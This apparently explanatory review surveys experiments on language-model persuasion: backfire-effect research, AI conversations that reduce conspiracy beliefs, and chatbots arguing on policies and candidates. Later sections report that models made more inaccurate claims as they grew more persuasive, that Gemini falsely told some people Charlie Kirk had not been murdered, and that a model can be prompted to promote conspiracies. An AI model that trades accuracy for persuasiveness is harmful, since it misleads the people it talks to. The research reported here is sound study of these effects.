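# Belief change without backlash in conversations with language models

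## What counts as backlash, and how would an experiment detect it?

Since 2024, researchers have run experiments in which a person has a short conversation with a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model argues against something the person believes, such as a conspiracy theory, or in favour of a policy or a candidate. On average, people come away closer to the position it argued for, often for weeks, and few seem to harden against the message. Many scholars in psychology and political science had come to expect the opposite, that challenging people's views tends to entrench them. How far the new results overturn that expectation depends on what counts as entrenchment and whether the experiments could have detected it.

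Some of these experiments measure beliefs and others measure attitudes. A belief is a person's estimate of how likely a factual claim is to be true, which researchers usually collect as a rating from 0 to 100. An attitude is how far a person favours or opposes a policy, a candidate or a group. A person's beliefs can change without their attitudes changing, so an experiment on beliefs does not establish what happens to attitudes. *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (Nyhan, 2021) describes studies in which people accepted a correction but then assigned blame for the facts in whatever way suited their party, or did not change their opinion.

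### Four things that people call backlash

In the simplest form of backlash, a backfire effect, people who receive a message end up, on average, further from the position it argues for than a control group that did not receive it. *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020), a review of research on corrections, counts a correction as backfiring only if belief in the false claim ends up higher than it was before the correction or than it would have been without one. A correction that people half ignore, or that works for a week and then wears off, has not backfired. This definition excludes several papers that other researchers often cite as evidence of backfire, including a set of interviews in which nobody measured belief change.

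An average can also hide a group that moved the other way. A message might persuade most people but backfire among committed conservatives, for example. Nearly all the backfire effects in the literature on political corrections appear only in subgroups, and the subgroups differ from paper to paper: people very worried about vaccine side effects in one, Republicans with a strong interest in politics in another, politically knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin in a third. This is a reason to be a little suspicious, because a researcher who checks twenty subgroups at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance should expect about one to cross it by luck. Luck would be a poor explanation if corrections kept backfiring in the same group across studies, but Swire-Thompson and her co-authors found no such group.

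Reactance is the anger and counterarguing (producing objections, aloud or silently) that come from feeling that someone is trying to limit one's freedom to decide. A person can experience it without changing any belief. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence in which a person believes he is free to do or think something, something threatens that freedom, the threat arouses reactance, and he tries to get the freedom back. One possible outcome is a backfire effect ("boomerang" in the reactance literature), in which he embraces what the message warned against. He may also disparage the speaker or encourage someone else to do the forbidden thing.

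For decades researchers inferred reactance from such outcomes. Since work by Dillard and Shen in 2005, they have mostly measured it directly, as anger plus negative thoughts. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, used a typical questionnaire. Participants rated how irritated, annoyed, aggravated and angry the message made them, and whether their thoughts while watching were mostly unfavourable, negative or bad. Separate items covered the threat itself, such as whether the message "tried to pressure me". In other studies, such as *When Visual Communication Backfires*, a study of campaign images, participants type out their thoughts and researchers sort the critical ones by hand.

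Forceful wording raises these scores, which are higher after messages full of "must" and "should" than after messages with "perhaps" and "possibly". In one experiment that Rosenberg and colleagues describe, students drank more after a forceful anti-drinking message than after a mild one. That comparison alone shows only that tone matters. Finding out whether the forceful message was worse than no message requires a comparison with students who got none.

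Attitude polarization, the last of the four, occurs when people on opposite sides of an issue end up further apart after seeing the same information. It can happen without any backfire. Suppose supporters of a policy start at 80 on a 0–100 scale and opponents at 20, and both read an argument for the policy. If supporters rise to 90 and opponents to 22, the gap grows from 60 points to 68, even though both groups moved in the direction of the argument. If both groups rise by five points, the gap stays at 60, which is closer to what Nyhan reports from recent work on factual information. In the classic study claiming polarization, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) instead had students read evidence on both sides of the death penalty debate.

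### The units

These studies report a treatment effect, which is the average change among people who got the persuasive message minus the average change in the control group. If belief falls by 10 points in the treated group and by 2 in the control group, the treatment effect is −8 points. Differences between percentages are measured in percentage points, so a rise from 32% to 64% is a rise of 32 percentage points, even though the percentage doubled. A standardized effect size is the treatment effect divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average), so that readers can compare studies that used different scales. A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate, calculated by a method that would include the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the experiment.

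### How the worry arose, and how it shrank

The modern worry about backlash comes largely from *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010). In autumn 2005, Nyhan and Reifler had 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock news story about a speech by President George W. Bush that could leave a reader thinking Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. For a randomly chosen group of students, the story then described the Duelfer Report, which documented that Iraq had neither stockpiles nor an active programme. All the students then rated their agreement with the statement that Iraq had the weapons but hid or destroyed them just before American forces arrived.

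Among the 97 students who were not conservatives, agreement was 22% without the correction and 13% with it. Among the 33 conservatives, it was 32% without the correction and 64% with it. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that counterarguing might explain the higher agreement among conservatives who saw the correction. People who argue hard enough against unwelcome information may end up with more reasons for their old view in mind than before, and so report a more extreme opinion.

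The sample included only 33 conservatives. If they split about evenly between the two versions of the story, each student accounted for about 6 percentage points in their group's result, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the 32-point difference runs from about zero to 64. The paper's own test, which used the full five-point scale and all 130 students, was statistically significant. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the Iraq experiment in spring 2006 with simpler wording, the correction instead made conservatives less likely to believe Iraq had the weapons. They also separately analysed people who named Iraq as the country's most important problem, only eight of whom were to the right of centre. The correction had no statistically clear effect in that group, though the 2020 review lists it as a second case of backfire.

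A correction about tax cuts did backfire in the 2006 round. Among 60 conservatives, agreement that Bush's cuts had raised government revenue rose from 36% to 67%. A correction of a liberal misperception, that Bush had banned stem cell research, did not change liberals' views. A test of a claim from a Michael Moore film, reported only in a footnote, found no notable effect. In total, two of the five experiments produced a backfire, both in the conservative subgroup.

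Nyhan has since written that journalists and some scholars took this finding to mean that corrections in general make things worse, or that backfire is the main reason false beliefs last. He now thinks backfire effects are "extremely rare in practice", and that false beliefs persist because corrections seldom reach the people who need them, their effects fade, and politicians keep repeating the claims.

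Two other political scientists, Wood and Porter (2016), made the largest attempt to find more cases. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, they ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people and tested corrections on 52 issues, choosing polarized ones where backfire should be most likely. No correction backfired. An earlier version, with 8,100 people and 36 issues, did find one case, again about Iraq's weapons, but Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, reported that the effect disappeared when Wood and Porter phrased the same correction more simply. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. Ideology therefore had some effect on how well corrections worked, but did not reverse their direction.

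Those experiments tested factual beliefs, while Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, also measured attitudes. In June 2016, within weeks of the Orlando nightclub mass shooting, when the topic was especially heated, they showed evidence for or against gun control to a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans. They found no backlash among supporters or opponents of stricter laws, and none in two further experiments on other issues.

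### Why counting the people who moved the wrong way misleads

Suppose participants rate their belief in a false claim before and after a persuasive conversation, and a quarter of them believe it more afterward. That increase does not by itself show that the conversation backfired for them.

Even if the conversation lowered everyone's belief by exactly 12 points, some participants would score higher afterwards, because people do not place themselves precisely on a 0–100 scale. Someone who is "fairly sure" may put 70 on Monday and 85 on Thursday without having changed her mind. Suppose this noise spreads the measured changes in a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of −12 and a standard deviation of 20. Zero change is then 12/20 = 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, and about 27% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point. So about 27% of participants would show a rise although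 nobody's belief rose.

In a control group with the same noise and no true change, half of the members would score higher the second time. Compared with that 50%, the 27% is a sign of persuasion. Without a control group, the number of people who moved the wrong way can't show whether there was backlash.

Real data look much like this. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, had people rate 21 false claims on a scale from 0 to 10, corrected the claims for some of them and not for others, and asked everyone again three weeks later. They counted a person as having moved up on a claim if the rating rose by two points or more. In the first experiment, with 388 people, this happened in 12.65% of cases with a correction and in 24.03% of cases without one. Part of the rise in the uncorrected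 group may be a familiarity effect, since people tend to find a claim more believable once they have met it before. The second experiment, with 532 people and proper random assignment, came out nearly the same, at about 14% and 25%. (The printed sentence attaches these two figures to the wrong groups, as the accompanying statistics make clear.)

The same team also found that the claims that "backfired" most were those that people in the uncorrected group rated inconsistently from one occasion to the next. The correlation between a claim's reliability and its backfire rate was −0.61 in one experiment and −0.73 in the other. Backfire was not most common on claims that mattered to people or that they had believed strongly, although one would expect that if it came from people defending their worldview.

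The 2020 review had already reported evidence of this. In the studies it covered, 81% of the reported backfire effects came from single-question measures. These measures showed backfire 37% of the time, compared with 8% for measures that combined several questions, which averages out some of the noise. The difference is consistent with noise causing the apparent backfire, but noise may not be the whole reason, since studies with longer questionnaires may differ in other ways too.

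Noise is most misleading when researchers look at people with extreme scores. Someone who rates a claim at 5 out of 100 has probably answered a little below her usual rating, because that rating could be well above 5 but only slightly below it. If asked again, she will tend to give a higher number. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and in a subgroup of people who started low it can be mistaken for backfire. Swire-Thompson and colleagues cite a study of 315 adults' views on vaccines, in which the people most favourable to vaccination became less so after reading material in its favour. The researchers who ran the study attributed this to regression to the mean.

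The same error can also inflate estimates of persuasion. If an experiment recruits only people who rate a conspiracy theory highly, their ratings will drift down the second time they are asked, whatever happens in between. Without a control group, some of that drift would be counted as persuasion.

In both cases, the remedy is to assign people at random to the persuasive message or a control condition and take ratings before and after in both groups. Ideally, the control group reads or discusses something comparable that neither supports nor disputes the claim. An experimenter who wants to look at subgroups names them before seeing the data. Nyhan and Reifler's original experiments had random assignment and a control group, but participants gave ratings only after the story, so the few conservatives in the two groups could have differed from the start.

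### What even a good experiment leaves open

Guess and Coppock put the remaining difficulty formally. For each person *i* there are two possible outcomes, the attitude she would report after the message, Yᵢ(message), and the attitude she would report without it, Yᵢ(control). Her individual effect is the difference,

τᵢ = Yᵢ(message) − Yᵢ(control),

and she backlashes if τᵢ has the opposite sign to the one the message aims for. But nobody can observe τᵢ, because each person either gets the message or doesn't. Random assignment allows an estimate of the average of τᵢ, over everyone or within a subgroup. If that average clearly has the wrong sign, then at least some people backlashed. If it has the right sign, some people may have backlashed all the same, outnumbered or outweighed by the rest. An experiment can therefore demonstrate backlash, and it can never fully rule it out.

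Comparing the spread of scores between groups is a partial check for backlash. In the worked example, the control group's scores have a standard deviation of 20. Suppose the standard deviation is 25 in the group that had the conversation. If the noise is the same in both groups and unrelated to the effects, true individual effects must have a standard deviation of 15, because 20² + 15² = 25². If those effects follow a bell curve around −12, about 21% of people moved the wrong way. But the same figures arise with no backfire if about 39% of people dropped by about 31 points and everyone else stayed the same. Guess and Coppock therefore treat extra spread as only partly informative. In their gun control experiment, the scores were about equally spread in every group, so this ambiguity did not arise.

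In this literature, "no backlash" means that no average, for the whole sample or for any subgroup the researchers examined, moved opposite to the intended direction by more than chance would explain. The strength of that finding depends on the size of the experiment and on which subgroups and issues the researchers examined. Some have run harder tests, as Yamil Velez and Patrick Liu did by studying the issues that people care about most.

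### One advocate or two

Most experiments with chatbots use a one-sided dialogue, in which a single AI argues for one position. The alternative is paired AI advocacy, in which two AIs, or one AI in two roles, argue opposite sides of a question to the same person. A non-expert who hears only one skilled advocate may not know enough to notice what the advocate left out. A second AI on the other side can supply the missing evidence and point out mistakes, so the listener doesn't have to think up every objection alone.

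Pairing the advocates also changes what an experimenter can measure. A backfire effect is a shift away from the position a message argues for, so it can't be defined for a pair of opposed messages, because whichever way a person moves, one of the advocates was arguing for it. For factual questions with a known answer, the experimenter can instead test whether beliefs end up closer to the truth than they do after one advocate or none. Attitudes usually have no correct answer, so the experimenter can measure polarization, which is whether the two camps end up further apart than comparable people who never heard the debate.

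## Do conversations with an AI reduce conspiracy beliefs, and does the change last?

If a persuasive AI causes backlash in anyone, it should do so in people who believe conspiracy theories. These theories explain events as the secret work of powerful people, so a believer can read missing evidence as a sign of a cover-up and an expert's denial as part of the plot. Psychologists have also argued that such theories meet psychological needs, such as feeling in control or unusual, and that people who want to believe them will explain away the facts.

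Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), tested whether conversations with an AI reduce conspiracy beliefs in about 2,000 believers. They suspected that earlier debunking had failed because believers often know a great deal about their theory and rely on different evidence, so a standard rebuttal tends to miss the points that matter to a particular person. A language model can respond to the specific evidence each person gives.

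### The experiment, step by step

The participants were American adults who take online surveys for pay. Each described, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they found credible, and then the evidence or events that had led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo, then the newest version of OpenAI's GPT-4, summarized the answer in one sentence. The participant rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and this rating was the "before" measurement.

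About 60% of people, chosen at random, then discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo. The model received the sentence, the rating and the person's written reasons, with an instruction to "very effectively persuade" them out of the belief. The conversation had three rounds of messages and took 8.4 minutes on average, and the model's replies were often hundreds of words long. The other 40% had a conversation in the same format about the American medical system, their experiences with firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI, and everyone rated their sentence again afterwards.

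The analysis leaves out people whose first rating was below 50 and people whose answer did not describe a conspiracy theory. The control group shows how much regression to the mean this selection produced.

In Costello and colleagues' first study, from January 2024, conspiracy belief fell by about 21% in the treated group and 1% in the control group. The treatment effect was a drop of 16.8 points (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). For the second study, in February and March, they removed an opening questionnaire about popular conspiracy theories, in case it had suggested ideas to participants, and disabled pasting to stop participants from submitting replies written by a chatbot. The effect was 12.3 points (interval 10.1 to 14.7). It was 11 points in a smaller sample from a survey company whose respondents pay less attention.

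Based on these figures, the average believer's rating in the first study fell from a little over 80 to about 65, which still indicates belief. After the conversation, 27.4% of the treated group doubted their theory, rating it below the midpoint of 50, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

This is still a large effect compared with earlier research. The standardized effect in the first study was 1.15, whereas a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) had found an average of 0.16 for interventions against conspiracy beliefs. The comparison somewhat overstates the chatbot's advantage. Everyone in the first study's sample started at 50 or above, so their scores varied less, and dividing by a smaller standard deviation gives a larger standardized effect. Many of the earlier studies also used randomly chosen crowd workers, whose beliefs were weaker at the start and had less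 room to fall.

The effect did not depend much on the topic. The researchers sorted the theories into 12 types, and belief fell significantly for all but one, including theories about fraud in the 2020 presidential election (10.6 points) and about COVID-19 (11.8 points). The conversations also slightly reduced belief in theories that were not discussed. Participants in the first study rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. For undiscussed theories they had initially rated above 50, belief dropped by 9.4 points in the treated group and 3.3 in the control group. Most of the control group's drop is presumably regression to the mean, since nobody had argued with that group about conspiracies.

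The effect on behaviour is less clear. Treated participants said they were more willing to unfollow accounts that promote their theory and to ignore or argue with people who believe it, but their willingness to join a protest in its favour did not clearly change. An attempt to measure behaviour directly, by inviting people to sign a petition against their theory, failed because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the petitions badly. For example, it wrote a petition for greater openness about aliens for a person who thought the government was hiding them.

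A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims from sample conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading. The method does not guarantee accuracy, though, and *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that a model instructed to promote a conspiracy theory can increase belief in it.

### The data problem and the correction

In June 2026 the journal Science attached an expression of concern to the article. Journals issue such notices while they look into a possible problem. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, a summary from the journal's publisher, describes two faults. The screening rules in the published analysis code did not match those in the article, and an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand had reported both faults to the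 journal themselves, after learning that some of the article's figures were hard to reproduce. They also supplied a corrected analysis and said its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

The accepted manuscript gives inconsistent participant counts. Its methods section lists 774 analysed participants in the first study and 1,553 in the second, a total of 2,327, but its abstract gives 2,190. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand deposited corrected data in Dryad, a public repository, with 748 and 1,346 participants after screening. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 have complete ratings from before and after the conversation. The abstract accompanying the data still reports a reduction in belief of about 20% that remained two months later.

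As of early December 2026, Science does not appear to have published the correction itself. The 16.8 and 12.3 points are the 2024 article's figures and may shift a little. The corrected effect sizes are in a separate package on Zenodo, another repository. The second study lost the most people, about 13% of those in the manuscript's count. If the correction only removed them, the effect among everyone else would be zero only if those removed had shown an average effect of more than 90 points on a 100-point scale.

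Some evidence also comes from outside the team. Brendan Nyhan, whose 2010 paper with Jason Reifler did much to spread the idea of backfire, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). That is reassuring, though a remark to a reporter carries less weight than a published paper with numbers in it. The outside evidence matters more because Costello, Pennycook and Rand also co-authored most of the follow-up experiments.

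### Did any group move the other way?

An average drop of 12 to 17 points could hide a group whose belief grew stronger. The most likely candidates are participants who gave their theory the highest rating for importance to their worldview. Their belief did fall less, by an estimated 5.84 points (confidence interval 0.33 to 11.35). The true average effect for this group could therefore be close to zero, but even a small average increase in belief would be hard to reconcile with that interval.

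Costello and colleagues also searched for groups in which the conversations backfired, without specifying the groups in advance. They used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that repeatedly splits the sample by characteristics such as age, trust and strength of belief to find where the treatment effect differs, then estimates an effect for each combination of characteristics. Every estimate was a reduction in belief, and across the resulting subgroups the reductions ranged from 6.56 to 20.54 points. They ranged from 6.7 to 13.6 points for people with minimal trust in AI, who might be expected to resist its arguments, and from 4.5 to 17.7 points for people who called their theory extremely important. The 4.5-point estimate falls outside the overall range, probably because the two ranges summarize the estimates at different levels.

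This is better evidence than hand-picked subgroups would provide, because the method could have found a subgroup in which the conversations backfired. But its estimates are averages, so they could miss a few people in every group whose beliefs grew stronger for reasons the survey didn't cover. The researchers also chose the method after they had collected the data.

About 1.2% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of experiments on human subjects. When GPT-4 Turbo argued against these, belief rose by an estimated 6.5 points relative to the control group. This can't be counted as a backfire, because there were so few of these participants that the confidence interval runs from −39 to +52. But the effect did differ significantly from the effect on the other theories. That is some sign that people were responding to the quality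 of the arguments, although it may equally be that the model argued weakly against something it had learned was true.

The researchers put the chatbot on a public website, DebunkBot, and *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) examines the ratings that visitors agreed to share. After the conversation, 61% were less certain of their theory, 23% had not changed and 17% were more certain. The site has no control group, so we cannot tell from these figures whether the conversation persuaded people or backfired. The visitors chose to come, and 68% of those who gave a party leaned Democratic. The site invited them to "Test your beliefs against an AI", which may have encouraged some to treat it as a contest. The two most common pairs of ratings were 100 followed by 100 and 0 followed by 0, and the visitors who gave the second pair never believed the theory.

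### Antisemitic theories

Someone who thinks the moon landing was staged may have little at stake in the belief. But theories about Jewish control of governments or banks are centuries old and tied to prejudice and, for some people, to religious or ethnic identity. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,224 Americans who rated at least one of six such theories above 50, as about half of the people they surveyed did. The Anti-Defamation League published their report, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*.

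The data come from January 2025, and the persuader this time was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was instructed to make the strongest case it could without scolding, and not to assume that a definitive argument would alienate people. Belief fell 13.1 points more than in a control group that discussed working from home (95% confidence interval 10.5 to 15.7), similar to the effect in the 2024 experiments.

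The most useful addition is a third group. These participants also chatted about working from home, but then read a message stating, without evidence, that an AI had evaluated their belief and concluded it was a conspiracy theory, and that conspiracy theories are dangerous. Rabb and colleagues included the message to address the concern that people lower their ratings simply because they can tell what the experimenter wants. The message makes that at least as obvious as a conversation does, yet the conversation lowered belief by 9.3 points more. If the message captures all of the pressure to please the experimenter, that pressure could account for at most about 4 of the 13 points.

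The message is also a fair test of backlash, because under reactance theory people seem likely to resent an AI that calls their opinion dangerous without giving reasons. Participants may have resented it, but the experiment didn't measure anger or counterarguing. On average, belief still fell slightly in this group too.

The conversation worked less well on people who believed most strongly in the six theories overall and on those who liked Jews least. Although participants' belief in an antisemitic theory dropped, their favourability towards Jews, on a scale from 0 to 100, did not change significantly across the whole sample. Among the 266 people who started below 50 on that scale, favourability rose by 7.3 points relative to the control group. Regression to the mean does not explain this rise, because it would have affected the control group too.

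### Theories about events a week old

A language model can draw on decades of investigation and rebuttal when discussing a theory about the Kennedy assassination, but it has almost none to draw on for an event that happened last week. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports one experiment run 3 to 11 days after a gunman shot and wounded Donald Trump in July 2024, and another run about a week after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The analyses cover 472 and 1,042 people, respectively, with conspiratorial views of the event.

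In each experiment, half of the participants talked with a version of Google's Gemini that tried to change their minds, a quarter debated cats and dogs with Gemini, and a quarter read a list of 15 checked facts about the shooting, with citations from news organizations. The persuasive conversation lowered belief in the person's own theory by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment compared with the pet debate. Compared with the list, it lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points, so reading the facts alone had little effect.

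These effects are roughly half the size of those for older theories, which fits the idea that the model had less information to use. In the Trump conversations, it relied less on facts and logic than models did with classic theories, and more on asking questions and arguing for withholding judgement while so little is known. In 34 of the Kirk conversations, Gemini wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered, but excluding those conversations hardly changes the results.

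Neither experiment showed signs that the most committed believers hardened their views. In the Trump experiment, the effect did not vary reliably with initial belief, and in the Kirk experiment, it was somewhat larger for people who started with stronger beliefs. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) ran separate experiments with Republicans who thought the 2020 election was stolen, and also found the largest drops among the strongest deniers.

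This kind of evidence could be biased, however, because people who hate being argued with can quit before giving a second rating. The problem is clearest in the Trump experiment, where 32 people quit the debunking group, against three in the pet debate and none in the fact-list group. Costello, Rabb and colleagues first counted people who quit as unchanged. They then ran a stricter test, which discards the most extreme scores from the groups that lost fewer people, in whichever direction weakens the result most. Under this test, belief in people's own theories still fell more in the debunking group than in the pet debate, but the difference from the fact-list group might be zero. In the Kirk experiment, where 28, 12 and 3 people quit the same three groups, all the results held under the stricter test. In the 2024 experiments, fewer than 4% of people dropped out, at similar rates in both groups,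 so the problem barely arises there.

### How long the change lasts

Persuasion usually fades, often within days. In the first 2024 study, researchers asked participants to rate their belief in their theory again after 10 days, when 631 replied, and after two months, when 529 did. Neither follow-up found a significant change in belief since the end of the conversation, and the estimated change over the two months was 0.03 points.

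About a third of the participants were missing by the two-month follow-up, and they might have been the ones who relapsed. Costello and colleagues checked by assuming that everyone who missed the follow-up had returned to their original rating, which reduced the effect from 16.8 points to 12.7. Their description of this check is a bit puzzling because it gives the share of missing participants as 14%, while the methods section reports dropout of about 16% after 10 days and 32% after two months. If a third of participants had been reset to their original ratings, I would expect the effect to shrink more than it did. Still, participants who left after the conversation did not differ from those who stayed in how strongly they initially believed.

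The follow-up to the antisemitism experiment was less encouraging. Of the 1,224 participants, 896 came back after five to six weeks. Average belief in the debunking group fell from 82.3 before the conversation to 67.4 just after it, then rose to 70.3 at the follow-up, so 80% of the original drop remained. But the control group's average had fallen in the meantime, as tends to happen when people are chosen for high ratings, so the gap between the groups narrowed by more than the rise in the debunking group's average.

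Rabb and colleagues estimated that 49% of the immediate change survived to the follow-up. They used each person's immediate change to predict the change still present at the follow-up, on a scale where 1 would mean that all of it lasted and 0 that none did. This method can't establish by itself that the conversation caused the lasting part, because it doesn't compare randomly assigned groups. A direct comparison of the groups also showed lower belief among people who had talked with the debunking chatbot, but no lasting difference in attitudes among those who had started out unfavourable to Jews.

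The evidence of lasting effects is only suggestive for the two shootings. The later surveys asked about new events instead of the original theories, so they tested whether scepticism carries over. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police charged a man with a second one, and 270 of the original believers answered questions about it. Those who had talked with the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of thinking that the truth would stay hidden from most people.

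The Kirk follow-up was larger, and the researchers had registered its analysis in advance. They asked 872 people about an attack on a church in Michigan. The conversation about Kirk had made no detectable difference to conspiracy beliefs about the church attack, with an estimated drop of 0.5 points and a confidence interval from a 3.3-point drop to a 2.4-point rise. Belief in a set of other popular theories was 3.3 points lower, but this result was only just statistically significant, and it was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned.

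### Would thinking it over have done the same?

People tend to overestimate how well they can explain things, and to lose some confidence when they try. A debunking chatbot might therefore work partly by making believers spell out their reasons, and the counterevidence might contribute little.

Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, studied 2,036 people. For each person in three of the groups, they picked a conspiracy theory that the person had rated between 6 and 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, as near to 8 as possible. One group talked with a chatbot that asked about their reasons and doubts and offered no facts of its own. Another typed out their reservations about the theory, and the third typed out their reasons for believing it. Belief fell in all three groups, even the one that listed only reasons to believe,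 and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. In a fourth group, belief in harmless statements about food, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, fell about as much.

The experiment had no group that rated the statement twice without reflecting on it, so the drop probably includes some regression to the mean. In the control group of the first 2024 study, ratings of theories that started above 50 fell by 3.3 points out of 100, which suggests a drop of roughly a third of a point on the scale that Meyer and colleagues used. Their design can't separate regression to the mean from the effect of reflection.

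The 2024 experiments at least partly rule out the possibility that beliefs weakened because people spelled out their reasons. Everyone, including the control group, wrote out their theory and the evidence for it before first rating their belief in it, so any effect of the writing on their confidence had already happened. The control group's belief then fell by only 1% in one study and 3% in the other, too little for the writing to explain the drops of around 20% in the treated groups.

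A narrower version of the objection remains. The treated group kept thinking about their theory for another eight minutes while the control group talked about pets or firefighters, and that extra time might have reduced belief somewhat even with a chatbot that only asked questions. An experiment could settle this by comparing such a chatbot with one that argues and with an unrelated chat. Costello, Rabb and colleagues already attribute the effect to facts and evidence, based on *Just the facts*, an experiment that varied the conversation in eight ways.

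In the reflection study, the third of participants who scored highest on a tendency to see conspiracies everywhere did not change significantly after any of the exercises. Some estimates suggested that their belief had increased, so Meyer and colleagues warned that reflection might backfire for them. In the 2024 experiments, people in the top tenth on a similar measure lowered their belief by 9.1 points relative to the control group (confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4). The two studies used different questionnaires and scales, so the comparison is loose, but the difference is hard to explain if reflection alone produced the effects in both.

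## Do conversations about policies and candidates also persuade without backlash?

A conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, so enough evidence can show that it is false. But evidence alone can't settle whether a country should admit fewer immigrants, or who should lead it. Two people can agree on every fact about immigration and still disagree about the policy, because one worries more about housing costs and the other about separated families. A chatbot could therefore win every factual point in such a conversation without changing the person's attitude.

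Party identity may give people another reason to resist persuasion. A voter who concedes a point about the other party's candidate may feel disloyal to friends and relatives who vote as she does. Since there is no agreed right answer about whom to support, she can also keep finding new reasons to favour her side. If counterarguing leads to backfire effects, it should do so in these conversations. But many people have no firm opinion on many policies, and so have little to defend. Experiments therefore need to cover candidates people feel strongly about as well as policies they have hardly considered.

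### Hundreds of policies

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated three statements about one issue on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. A model then argued for a position the researchers had fixed in advance, so some participants already agreed with it. People could leave after two exchanges, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes. Afterwards they rated the same statements again. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

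The average treatment effect was 9.4 points towards the model's position, and 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed. The second figure is more useful for judging backlash, because those people had an opinion to defend. But an average can be positive even if some people moved away from the model's position, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not report whether more people did so than in the control group. The absence of backlash is therefore an inference from a large positive effect.

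The conversations also seem not to have caused attitude polarization. People who disagreed moved by 15.2 points and the whole sample by 9.4, so the others must have moved by less than 9.4. The two camps heard the same case and ended up closer together, partly because someone who starts at 90 can rise by only 10 points.

Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. The conversation moved people 2.94 points (41%) more than the message when GPT-4o wrote both, and 3.60 points (52%) more with GPT-4.5, so the messages alone must have moved people by about 7 points. Conversations persuaded people more even though they gave them a chance to object. However, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages.

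The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Each model received one of eight instructions at random. The most effective, to supply plenty of facts and evidence, had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. But with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the fact-heavy instruction, compared with 78% under the others. The 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive had an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

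False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make information up, its persuasiveness did not significantly change. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

### Arguing with people who have already taken a side

Two studies from Yale University looked more closely at opponents and compared chatbots with campaign advertisements. In the second experiment in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet argued for one of three positions. The two liberal positions were that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, and that transgender people should be allowed to use the restroom matching the gender they live as. The conservative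 position was that the federal minimum wage should stay at $7.25 an hour. Other participants watched either a real campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds or an unrelated video.

The chatbot was about as persuasive as the advertisements. Among people who had opposed its position, it moved attitudes toward that position by 0.55 points on tuition, 0.35 on restrooms and 0.51 on the minimum wage, on a five-point scale. All three effects are larger than those for the whole sample and several times their standard errors (how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance). This is direct evidence that the chatbot did not, on average, backfire among opponents on these issues, which divide American voters along party lines.

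People who resented the chatbot might have quit before the final question. Among participants in the restroom conversations, 2.9% gave no final answer, compared with 0.1% of those who saw the unrelated video. The conversations raised the share of people supporting the policy by 6 percentage points, and more than half of that effect would remain even if everyone who left had ended up opposed to it.

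By August 2025, newer models were more persuasive than the advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested four models on 12,988 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. The chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points, and a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. The chatbots also raised opposition to a minimum wage increase by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement. The minimum wage comparison is less reliable because a technical fault left the advertisement blank, so the researchers substituted a figure from the 2025 study, adjusted for differences between the two samples.

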